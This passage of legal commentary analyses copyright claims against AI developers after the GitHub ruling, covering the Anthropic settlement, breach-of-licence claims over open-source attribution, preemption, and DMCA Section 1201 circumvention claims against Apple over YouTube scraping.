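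Developers may find it easier to avoid responsibility for what their users do. In the first half of 2026, the Supreme Court limited internet service providers' liability for infringement by their customers, according to Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026*. A chatbot company could argue for similar treatment when a user gets its chatbot to reproduce a song's lyrics. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because an internet provider carries material that other people send, whereas the chatbot company's own system produces the lyrics.

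Piracy claims have cost one developer more than any CMI claim has. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, mentioned in Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*, is roughly $3,000 per book. At that price, 10,000 pirated books would cost about $30 million, slightly more than the minimum for 10,000 CMI violations. *Doe v. GitHub* does not affect piracy claims, because they concern how the company got the books.

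### Breach of licence

The programmers' contract claims are stronger than their DMCA claim ever was. Sookman (2024) points out that GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI did not ask Judge Tigar to dismiss the contract claims in the motion he decided in January 2024, although they challenged most of the state-law claims. The companies have not yet tested the contract claims on the evidence.

These claims also avoid EFF's main objection, that a court would be inventing a duty of attribution for everyone, because the programmers say the companies accepted that duty when they used the code. Proving a financial loss on free code will be hard, but that could help the programmers ask for something other than money, since courts sometimes order a party to perform a contract when damages would be inadequate. An order to include the notices would give the programmers much of what they wanted from the DMCA,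 but a judge might hesitate to supervise how attribution is added to a language model's output.

News publishers and lyrics sites would find contract law less useful. They would have to show that the developer agreed to their terms of use, which is difficult when a crawler downloads a page without clicking on anything. Section 301 of the Copyright Act is another obstacle. When the lyrics site Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms, the Second Circuit held in 2022 that copyright law displaced the claim, because a promise not to copy largely duplicates copyright. A promise to give credit is easier to distinguish from copyright, which does not generally require credit. Open-source programmers therefore have a better contract claim than a website whose terms only forbid copying.

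### Bypassing technical protections

Section 1201 of the DMCA offers plaintiffs another way around the GitHub ruling because they do not have to show that anyone removed a notice. Ziff Davis tried to use it over robots.txt, and a group of YouTube creators is using it against Apple in California. The creators accuse Apple of scraping millions of videos to train its AI models, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*.

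Apple replies that the creators are suing under the wrong part of the law. Its argument probably depends on the difference between access and copying. Section 1201 forbids breaking a measure that controls access. If a measure only prevents copying, the section forbids supplying tools to break it, but not breaking it. Anyone can watch a public YouTube video, so Apple can argue that YouTube's protections restrict only downloading. The creators can answer that YouTube gives access to a stream through its own player but withholds the underlying file, which Apple had to get by other means. The creators' position is stronger than Ziff Davis's was, but it depends on what YouTube's software does and how Apple got past it.

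If the creators win that point, they avoid several problems that CMI plaintiffs face. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that circumventing an access control can violate Section 1201 even if it has no connection to infringement. Chhabria's argument that fair use leaves nothing to conceal would not carry over directly, since Section 1201(a) does not require concealment. The Ninth Circuit did leave open whether fair use might itself be a defence.

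Damages for circumvention are lower than for CMI violations, at $200 to $2,500 per act, but if a court counted one act for each of a million videos, the minimum would be $200 million.
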